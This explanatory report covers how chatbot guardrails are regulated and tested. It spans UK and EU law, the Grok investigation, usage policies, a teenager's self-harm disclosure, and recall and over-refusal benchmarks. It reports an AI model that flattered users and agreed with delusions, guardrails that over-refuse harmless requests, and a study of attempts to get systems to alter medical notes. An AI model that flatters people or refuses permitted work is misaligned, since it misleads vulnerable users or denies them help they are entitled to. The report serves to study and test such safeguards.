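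OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the duties. The US government objects that such rules target American companies and restrict free speech, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*. The Commission answers that the rules apply to companies from any country.

### The gap in the UK's law and the Grok investigation

The UK's Online Safety Act regulates services on which users share content, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it only talks to the user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Two chatbots built on the same model can therefore have different duties if only one can search the web.

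Even inside a regulated service, the law is hard to apply to chatbots. The law firm Taylor Wessing questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider itself controls counts as regulated content. The definition of illegal content is also a problem, because many offences require intent, which a chatbot doesn't have. A provider would have to ask what the person controlling the chatbot intended. When that person is the provider, it would in effect be asking whether it had committed a crime.

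For weeks around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generate sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on 12 January and concerns X, where users could share the images. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions, Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. The rules therefore applied to pictures Grok posted on X but mostly not to those it showed to one person in its own app.

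The case is still open, and Ofcom has not found that X broke the law. Its staff discovered that some unverified accounts could reach age-gated pornography. X then fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. On 14 October, Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case and narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. If the evidence supports it, the next formal step would be a provisional notice, to which X could respond. X could be fined up to 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue. The European Commission is also investigating Grok under the DSA.

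The UK government promised in February to close the gap, and took the power to do so in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) describes the consultation, opened on 8 December, on how to use that power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking only how to close the gap, and propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom. The category could include image, video and audio generators, as well as tools that act for a user. Providers would then have the same basic duty as other regulated services to assess the risk of illegal content and reduce it.

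The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. The proposal covers only illegal content. It would clearly cover encouraging suicide, but the new duties might not apply to a chatbot that gives a teenager harmful but lawful dieting advice.

### From a usage policy to a guardrail category

Company policy covers most of what the law leaves open. Chat companies publish usage policies that prohibit certain uses, often with only a few lines on each subject. The table summarises three of these policies as of late 2025.

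| Company | Self-harm | Sexual content involving adults |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Bans sexual violence and intimate content made without consent |
| Anthropic | Bans facilitating, promoting or glamorising the same things | Bans explicit content in general, including erotic role-play |
| Google (Gemini app) | Bans instructions for suicide or self-harm, including eating disorders | Bans pornography and erotic content |

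The policies are almost identical on self-harm but differ on sexual content, where OpenAI's published rule permits more than the others. No company gains much from helping users hurt themselves, but lawful erotic writing has paying customers, and companies disagree about whether to serve them.

None of these rules can go straight into a guardrail, because a usage policy describes what a customer may not do. A person who types that they want to die has broken no rule, but the guardrail still has to recognise the message so that the system can respond with help. OpenAI's moderation service therefore has three categories for self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, statements of intent by the speaker, and instructions. Llama Guard 3 has a single category, for answers that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm.

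Combining the subject, the act and the speaker gives a more usable rule. This version is illustrative.

| What the text does | If the user writes it | If the chatbot writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses self-harm in research, news or fiction | Allow | Allow, but block details of methods |
| Expresses distress or intent | Show crisis help and let the model answer | Allow only when the chatbot is reflecting the user's own words back |
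| Asks for or gives a method | Withhold the method and show crisis help | Block |
| Presents self-harm as a good choice | Show crisis help | Block |

The first row is the hardest to apply, because a person in danger can present a question as fiction. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager even for creative writing. The same text can therefore need different decisions, so the guardrail needs an estimate of the user's age as well as a score for the text.

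The published rule for a chat system, like a platform's, also leaves out the threshold, so one company could show crisis help at a probability of 0.01 and another, with identical wording, at 0.5.

### Commercial pressures on guardrails

Extreme posts on a social network drive other users away, so even a company that cares only about profit has some reason to remove them. The commercial case for filtering is weaker in a chat system, because nobody else reads a private chat. A refusal annoys a paying customer, who can take the same question to a competitor within seconds, and an unwise answer may please that customer. The main remaining reasons to filter are lawsuits, bad publicity, and the preferences of business customers and advertisers.

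The pressure to please users affects the chat model too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the San Francisco cases, because it was too flattering. The company said it had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and given them weight. A guardrail that screens for forbidden subjects would not have caught this, because a model can agree with someone's delusion in inoffensive words.

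Business customers want to set their own filters, and large providers let them within limits. Microsoft's cloud service scores text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and customers choose how severe a passage must be before the service blocks it. They need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. Google offers similar settings but always blocks some material, such as content that endangers children. Adjustable settings are sensible because a school and a crime novelist need different thresholds. A suicide-prevention charity may need the loosest self-harm filter on its users' messages, because almost every legitimate conversation would trigger a normal one.

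Adjustable filters make responsibility less clear. If a business loosens the setting and a user comes to harm, the business and the model's developer can each blame the other. SB 243 puts its duties on the operator that makes the companion chatbot available to users in California, and that operator will often be the business. A small company that rents a model therefore can't assume the developer has taken care of the crisis protocol.

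More recently, OpenAI has started showing adverts in ChatGPT, including in 31 European countries by the time of its designation. It says it labels them, keeps them separate from answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. When it announced adverts in January 2026, it also said it would not show them to users it believed to be under 18, or near subjects such as mental health. Advertisers may push a company towards stricter filtering, as they have on platforms. But advertising revenue grows with the time people spend in the product, and the states suing OpenAI already accuse it of building dependency. From January 2027, OpenAI must publish a repository of its adverts in the EU and include advertising in its risk assessment, which will let outsiders check some of these promises.

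OpenAI's plans for adult content show how commercial goals and safety can delay each other. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, on the principle of treating adults as adults. OpenAI missed that date and said it first wanted to get better at predicting users' ages. Releasing the product without a reliable age check would have created new legal risks in every country discussed above.

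At least one company has put filters ahead of sales. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic, which he heads, had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. This reverses the usual relationship between guardrails and revenue, since better filters now let the company earn money sooner. The pause is stronger evidence of commitment than a published policy because delay is expensive. But it mainly concerns people who would use a model to harm others, and does not show how Anthropic would weigh losing a subscriber against mishandling a conversation about self-harm. Tying releases to filters could also tempt a company to make the filters stricter than necessary, if strictness is easier to demonstrate than accuracy.

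### Free expression and child safety

Many people object to this kind of filtering on principle. A private conversation with a chatbot can resemble a diary, a search or a draft, and companies don't normally inspect those before letting someone continue. The First Amendment restrains only governments, so US users have little legal protection against a private filter. A handful of companies answer questions for more than a billion people, and if they all avoid the same subject, switching to a competitor won't help. Blocked users often can't see which rule was applied or appeal the decision.

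In 2024, The Future of Free Speech, the think tank that examined deleted comments in three European countries, reviewed the policies of leading chatbots. It found their rules on hate speech and misinformation vague and broader than international human-rights standards would allow for a government. Companies aren't governments, but the comparison shows how much lawful speech such rules can cover. A cautious filter is likely to block sexual-health advice and fiction about suicide.

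Those who put child safety first reply that a chatbot is a commercial product, so nobody loses a right to speak when a company stops it from encouraging a child to self-harm. Privacy also makes harm harder to notice. Ian Murray, the UK's online safety minister, said that parents "shouldn't have to wonder" what a chatbot is telling their child "behind a closed door". Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) finds that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that some turn to them for companionship. Even if only a small share of users are at risk, the number is large. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week.

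The reply is convincing for output checks that stop encouragement and instructions, but less so for rules that keep adults from lawful information because a child might ask the same question. Separate settings by age would address much of both arguments, but they require the company to guess or verify everyone's age. If software wrongly treated 2 percent of 100 million adults as teenagers, two million people would have to accept a restricted service or prove their age, perhaps with an identity document.

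The objection is strongest when a guardrail does more than block. OpenAI can alert the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs, after trained staff have reviewed signs of acute distress. Such an alert might save a life, but it might also expose the teenager to an abusive parent or teach others never to mention suicidal thoughts. OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contained signs of such thoughts. If a classifier caught 90 percent of those messages and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, then among 10 million messages it would flag 4,500 correctly and about 100,000 wrongly. Showing a helpline number in response to the wrongly flagged messages would do little harm, but alerting parents each time would do serious harm, so a person has to review those cases first.

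### One teenager's question

Suppose a 15-year-old writes to a general chatbot, "I keep hurting myself when I'm upset. How do I stop my mum finding out?" The teenager is disclosing self-harm, pleading for privacy and asking for help that could make the self-harm easier to continue.

The law determines only part of the answer. In California, if the chatbot counts as a companion, its operator must follow its published protocol and refer the user to a crisis service when the user shows signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the operator knows the user's age, it must also provide the reminders for minors. In the EU, ChatGPT's duties from January 2027 concern how well OpenAI manages such conversations overall, and do not prescribe a reply to this one. In the UK, encouraging or assisting serious self-harm is a crime, but the provider of a standalone chatbot with no search function has no duty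 under the Online Safety Act to guard against it until the new regulations take effect. A refusal with a helpline number would probably satisfy the letter of the law in all three places, but it would be a poor response to a frightened child.

The teenager has not broken company policy on self-harm, because disclosing it is not promoting it. The chatbot would break the policy if it suggested ways to hide wounds, because that would make further harm easier. The teenager's age is a separate problem, since Anthropic requires users to be 18, while OpenAI admits users from 13 with a parent's permission. A strict reading of Anthropic's terms would mean closing the account, but the middle of this conversation would be a very bad time to do that.

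A company's commercial goals can conflict. If it fears liability, it has reason to send a stock message and end the conversation, because a short transcript gives a lawyer less to quote. But it also wants to keep the user, which is a reason to make the system warm and agreeable, even to the point of agreeing to keep the secret. A company that earns money from adverts also has to make sure that none appears beside the reply.

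A good design would use the law as a minimum and company policy for the rest. The input check should detect the disclosure, show crisis contacts suited to the user's age and country, and pass the message to the chat model. The model can then respond kindly, explain that it won't help hide injuries, ask whether the teenager is in danger now, and help them plan how to tell their mother or another adult they trust. The output check should have a low threshold for blocking methods, concealment advice and encouragement, even if it sometimes blocks a harmless sentence. When it blocks a reply, it should have the model write another so that the teenager doesn't get a blank refusal.

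The system also needs to keep a record of the disclosure. If the teenager returns to the subject every night for a week, the risk has grown, even though each message might score no higher than the first. The Raine complaint describes hundreds of separate flags that allegedly led to nothing, so the company should decide in advance how many flags, over what period, trigger human review. The reviewer should read the conversation before deciding whether to contact a parent, particularly when the child has just said they are afraid of their mother finding out.

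## Testing a chat system's guardrails

A guardrail can miss content that the policy forbids, or it can block harmless content, an error known as over-refusal. A test has to measure both errors, because a guardrail can avoid either one completely by blocking everything or blocking nothing. Recall is the share of forbidden content that the guardrail catches, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests or answers that the system blocks or declines. For a guardrail tested on its own, the over-refusal rate is the same as the false positive rate in the statistical sense, but for a whole chat system it also includes refusals by the chat model.

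### A test procedure

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to add a guardrail to a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

1. Write the policy down, with separate rules for questions and answers and examples for each rule. The pharmacy might allow the maximum safe dose of a painkiller but forbid advice on using it for self-harm.
2. Collect violating, harmless and borderline conversations. Some of the harmless ones should be a random sample of real traffic. Others should resemble violations, such as a parent asking whether a child has swallowed a dangerous number of tablets. The set should include long conversations and every language and file type that customers use.
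3. Have at least two people label each conversation under the written policy without seeing the guardrail's verdict, and a third person settle disagreements.
4. Run the guardrail and calculate recall on the violating conversations and over-refusal on the harmless ones. Report the borderline ones separately.
5. Choose the threshold using one part of the set, and report results on another part that nobody used for tuning.
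6. Run the guardrail on live traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. After launch, keep labelling random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and repeat the test whenever the policy, the guardrail or the chat model changes.

Small test sets give imprecise results. If the guardrail catches 160 of 200 violations, its recall is 80 percent, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. Measuring over-refusal requires a larger sample because the rate should be much lower. Even if the guardrail blocks none of 300 harmless conversations, the true rate could be as high as 1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the team needs about 3,000 harmless conversations with no wrongful blocks.

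The best-known test of over-refusal is XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, all written by hand. The safe prompts contain words that often appear in unsafe requests, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse more selectively, calculates over-refusal from the safe prompts only, since refusing the others is correct. A separate model classifies each reply as a refusal or non-refusal. The researchers' software counts any classification it can't read as a non-refusal, so the reported over-refusal rate may be slightly too low.

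The team can choose a threshold more easily if it converts percentages into numbers of conversations. Suppose the pharmacy's customers have 100,000 harmless conversations and 100 violating ones a day.

| Threshold | Recall | Over-refusal | Violations caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92% | 2% | 92 | 2,000 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 0.5% | 80 | 500 |

The lower threshold catches 12 more violations but also flags 1,500 more harmless conversations, or 125 for each extra violation. That may be acceptable if the system only adds a helpline number, but not if it blocks the conversation and customers get no answer about their medicine. The pharmacy could therefore show the helpline number at 0.3 and block at 0.7.

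### How errors add up over a conversation

Error rates for single messages can make a guardrail seem less intrusive than it is. Suppose a system checks every question and every answer, and each check wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless text. A ten-turn conversation involves 20 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Combining checks also raises recall. If two checks each catch 80 percent of violations and their errors are independent, both miss 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so together they catch 96 percent.

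In practice errors are correlated, which lowers both figures. False alarms tend to cluster in conversations about sensitive subjects. Suppose a tenth of harmless conversations are about such subjects, and each check has a 4.1 percent chance of a false alarm in those and a 0.1 percent chance in the rest. The average is still 0.5 percent, but only about 7.5 percent of harmless conversations now include a wrongful block. For those about sensitive subjects, the figure is 57 percent.

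Checks also tend to miss the same violations, especially if their developers trained them on similar data. Suppose a tenth of violations use slang that neither check recognises, and each check independently catches 89 percent of the remaining violations. Each check then has a recall of 80 percent, but together they catch 89 percent of violations, not the 96 percent expected if all their misses were independent. If they always missed the same violations, the second check would add nothing. An operator should therefore measure the combined system's recall on whole conversations instead of calculating it by multiplying the vendor's figures.

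A rate of 0.5 percent is also optimistic for some general guardrails. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail from Alibaba that uses the chat model's internal signals and adds at most 2.3 percent to the processing time on a large model. Its versions flagged between 3.7 and 5.1 percent of requests in two collections of ordinary text requests, fewer than Qwen3Guard did. At 3.7 percent, about 31 percent of conversations with ten harmless requests would include a false alarm, again assuming independent errors. Most operators would want a higher threshold for flagging requests.

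### What the 2026 comparisons found

Artificial Analysis compared specialist guardrail models, OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose models on 7,232 prompts. Of these, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a public chatbot; 1,699 from WildGuardTest, which mixes human-written and artificial prompts; and 450 from XSTest. Artificial Analysis measured the share of unsafe prompts each model caught (recall), the share of safe prompts it allowed, and its delay. No model was best for every use, because some caught more unsafe prompts but blocked more safe ones, while others did the reverse. Artificial Analysis suggests favouring high recall for clinical tools and child safety, and fewer blocked safe prompts for consumer chat and creative tools.

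Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which supplies several of the tested models. It says it worked independently, and it published the instructions it gave each model so others can repeat the test. The comparison covered only users' prompts, although the output check usually matters more for a text chatbot. Models that accept a custom policy received one broad policy that the company had written, so a poor score could reflect the policy rather than the model. The delay test sent 450 prompts one at a time, so it doesn't show how long users would wait at busy times.

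*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some widely used guardrails on the same three collections. The table gives their F1 scores in percent.

| Guardrail | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode | 81 | 86 | 89 | 86 |
| WildGuard | 66 | 88 | 95 | 83 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 64 | 89 | 91 | 81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49 | 77 | 87 | 71 |

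Qwen3Guard does better than WildGuard on average in one mode and worse in the other, so a buyer who compared only the averages could choose a different product depending on the mode.

A good average score can also hide severe over-refusal. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Nemotron Content Safety* reports an F1 of 89 percent on WildGuard's data for one of NVIDIA's guardrail models. But the model wrongly flagged 26 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest and 67 percent of those in OR-Bench, another over-refusal test. Both tests use prompts chosen to cause mistakes, so the rates would be lower on ordinary traffic.

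#### When the required strictness changes

Companies change their policies, and one guardrail may serve customers with different rules. To test how guardrails handle such differences, Ding and colleagues collected 2,000 prompts and 2,000 answers and sorted them into five levels of severity. A strict policy counts everything above the lowest level as unsafe, while a loose policy counts only the top two levels. The researchers chose the best threshold for each guardrail under each policy, but Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts still fell from 83 percent under the strict policy to 67 percent under the loose one. On answers, it rose from 69 to 80 percent.

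Part of the fall comes from the test's design. Half of the prompts are unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 falls when violations are rarer. If a guardrail had 83 percent recall and a 17 percent false positive rate under both policies, its F1 would still drop from 83 to 71 percent.

The researchers' own guardrail, FlexGuard, gives each text a severity score from 0 to 100, and the operator sets the threshold. Its F1 on prompts fell only from 84 to 78 percent. Its 11-point lead over Qwen3Guard under the loose policy is more meaningful than either model's fall, because both were tested on the same prompts. But FlexGuard had an advantage because it was trained on a severity scale like the one used to label the test. The results are a reason to ask for a severity score, but a buyer should still check the score against its own policy.

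#### Specialist fields

General guardrails can miss harm that only an expert would notice. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the person is asking for help misleading people. The researchers built a test of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law, and trained a guardrail on similar material.

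| Guardrail | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| Microsoft's moderation service | 14.1% | 2.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The scores near zero are mostly due to differences between the test's policy and OpenAI's. The test includes fraud and unqualified professional advice, which none of OpenAI's five original moderation categories covered. OpenAI's service may detect hate speech well, but a bank that relied on it alone would be unprotected against these other risks.

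ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard comes largely from its specialist training data. Without that data, its F1 on prompts fell to 85.3 percent, almost the same as WildGuard's. Some of the benefit may not carry over to real customers' prompts, because an LLM wrote the specialist prompts for both training and testing. Three LLMs labelled the test, and people with banking experience checked only the finance items. Some labels are debatable. For example, the researchers classify a question about arbitrage betting as harmful, while noting that the practice isn't always illegal.

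#### Languages other than English

Wróbel and colleagues tested their Polish classifier, Bielik Guard, and several others on 3,000 random prompts from real Polish users. Annotators judged each flagged prompt by the rules of the guardrail that flagged it. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Guardrail | Prompts flagged | Correct flags | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
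| Bielik Guard, smaller version | 85 | 66 | 0.6% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard, an older Polish classifier | 206 | 65 | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, larger version | 323 | 44 | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, smallest version | 581 | 66 | 17.2% |

Three of the four guardrails made about the same number of correct flags, so they differ mainly in how many false alarms they raised. The multilingual models would have interrupted roughly one in eleven to one in six harmless Polish requests. An operator that tested only in English would probably not expect this.

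The comparison can't show which guardrail missed the fewest harmful prompts, because nobody labelled the prompts that all of them had passed. Some evidence suggests that reducing Bielik Guard's false alarms also lowered its recall. When its developers corrected the threshold for crime, precision on real prompts rose from 67 to 78 percent, but recall on a separate set of almost entirely crime-related prompts fell from 70 to 56 percent.

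#### Deployed systems

There is less public evidence about complete commercial systems than about guardrail models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, compared the guardrails of several commercial platforms and found that input filters often blocked harmless requests to review code. Output filters made few such mistakes. A company offering a programming assistant should therefore include plenty of ordinary code in its test set.

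*The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 6,300 attempts to get three commercial systems to alter medical notes. Refusal rates were low overall and varied much more with the document's format than with the wording of the request. This is a reason to test images and uploaded files as well as typed text. The study does not show whether the failures came from a separate guardrail or from the chat model's training.

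### Why scores can mislead

Every public test set reflects the policy of the people who labelled it. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) ranked 14 guardrails by recall on 79,331 texts. Qwen3Guard came first with 84 percent because the researchers counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered recall to 47 percent and put the model in tenth place. With the label counted as unsafe, the model also wrongly flagged about 46 percent of the safe texts. Harsh and colleagues argue that missing harmful content is worse than a false alarm, but few companies would accept a chatbot that blocked nearly half of all harmless messages.

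Most of the texts in that test, including all the safe ones, were labelled using Perspective's toxicity scores, with a score above 0.5 counted as unsafe. Raising this threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered Qwen3Guard's precision from 97 to 34 percent, although its verdicts stayed the same. The choice of labelling threshold can therefore affect measured precision much more than the choice of product.

A buyer could reject the same family of guardrail models as too lax or too strict, depending on which paper they read. In Harsh and colleagues' test, a small version of Google's ShieldGemma had the highest precision of all 14 models but missed 55 percent of unsafe texts. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guardrails, found that ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content.

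The mix of safe and unsafe prompts also affects F1. In the *PGuard* tests, five external guardrails scored between 64 and 72 percent on ToxicChat, and between 91 and 94 percent on XSTest. Only about 7 percent of ToxicChat prompts are toxic, while 44 percent of XSTest prompts are unsafe. A guardrail with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate on both would have an F1 of 70 percent on ToxicChat and 92 percent on XSTest. The mix alone could therefore explain most of the gap, so the lower ToxicChat scores aren't good evidence that guardrails handle real users' prompts badly. Reporting recall and over-refusal separately avoids this problem, because neither depends on the mix.

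Labellers also disagree, which limits what a small difference in scores can show. Ding and colleagues had an LLM propose a category and severity for each item, which people then checked. The LLM's label matched the human one for 70 percent of prompts and 63 percent of answers. The method let each annotator process about 90 items an hour instead of 25, but people who see a proposed answer may be more likely to accept it. Choi and colleagues removed items their LLMs disagreed on, so their test contains fewer of the ambiguous cases that cause trouble in practice.

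A guardrail's training data may also include the prompts used to test it, since public test sets circulate widely and developers may include them without realising it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91 percent on public prompts to 34 percent on new ones, while IBM's Granite Guardian lost only 6.5 percentage points. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a classifier that scored perfectly on a test set that overlapped with public data but scored zero on 200 unseen prompts. Memorisation would explain such results, but the new prompts may also have been harder or of a different kind. A private test set avoids both problems if it resembles the operator's traffic.

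Most public tests don't closely resemble a chat system's actual use. They usually consist of single prompts, so they would miss safeguards weakening in long conversations, a problem OpenAI has acknowledged. Error rates also vary between kinds of harmless material. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives false positive rates of 0.1 percent on questions about science diagrams, 3 percent on university-level exam questions and 6 percent on questions about scanned documents. NVIDIA advises developers to test the model on data from their own use.

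Deliberate evasion needs a separate test. Ordinary traffic contains few skilled attempts to get round a guardrail, and a test set of such attempts doesn't show how the system treats ordinary users. Specialists should carry out this test, and the operator should keep the details private while it fixes any weaknesses. Old results have limited use because people adapt once they know what a guardrail detects.

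### The case for shared benchmarks

Without shared tests, buyers would have to rely on scores that each vendor obtained on data it chose. Bassani and Sanchez built *GuardBench*, which combines 40 data sets, because researchers could not easily compare results across papers. It came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and includes tests in French, German, Italian and Spanish, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. IBM had an obvious reason to publicise a ranking that its own models led, but competitors can check the result by running the same test.

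Shared tests also help companies that can't afford to label thousands of conversations, and can reveal serious faults such as a very high rate of over-refusal. Some of their weaknesses can be fixed. *GuardSet-X* (2025) draws on more than 150 real safety policies from eight fields, so it doesn't judge every product by one company's rules. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they come from the same version of the data, with the same labels, measure, threshold rule and test software. It also marks results where the developer had trained the guardrail on the test data.

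Public benchmarks are useful for shortlisting guardrails, but they are not enough for choosing a threshold or approving a launch, because no public benchmark covers the operator's own policy and customers.

### What a buyer or auditor should ask for

- The written policy behind the test, with examples, and a list of the ways in which it differs from the buyer's policy.
- Recall and over-refusal for each kind of harm and each language, at the threshold that will apply in the live product. The vendor should give the number of test items as well as percentages.
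- The share of harmless conversations of typical length that include at least one wrongful block, and the recall of all the checks working together.
- An account of who wrote and labelled the test items, how often the labellers disagreed, and whether the developer used any of the items in training.
- Delay under normal load, including the slowest 1 percent of requests as well as the average.
- Results from a background run on the buyer's own traffic, with labels for a random sample of what the guardrail passed.
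- The individual verdicts, so that an auditor can relabel some of them and run a private test set.
- A summary of recent tests of deliberate evasion and of what the vendor fixed afterwards.
- Notice before the vendor changes the model, with enough time to repeat the test.

Even if vendors don't agree to all of this, a buyer can still run 300 ordinary messages from its own customers through a trial version and read everything the guardrail flags. That takes an afternoon and would reveal a problem as large as the multilingual models had in Polish, where 300 harmless messages would have produced about 28 to 52 false alarms.
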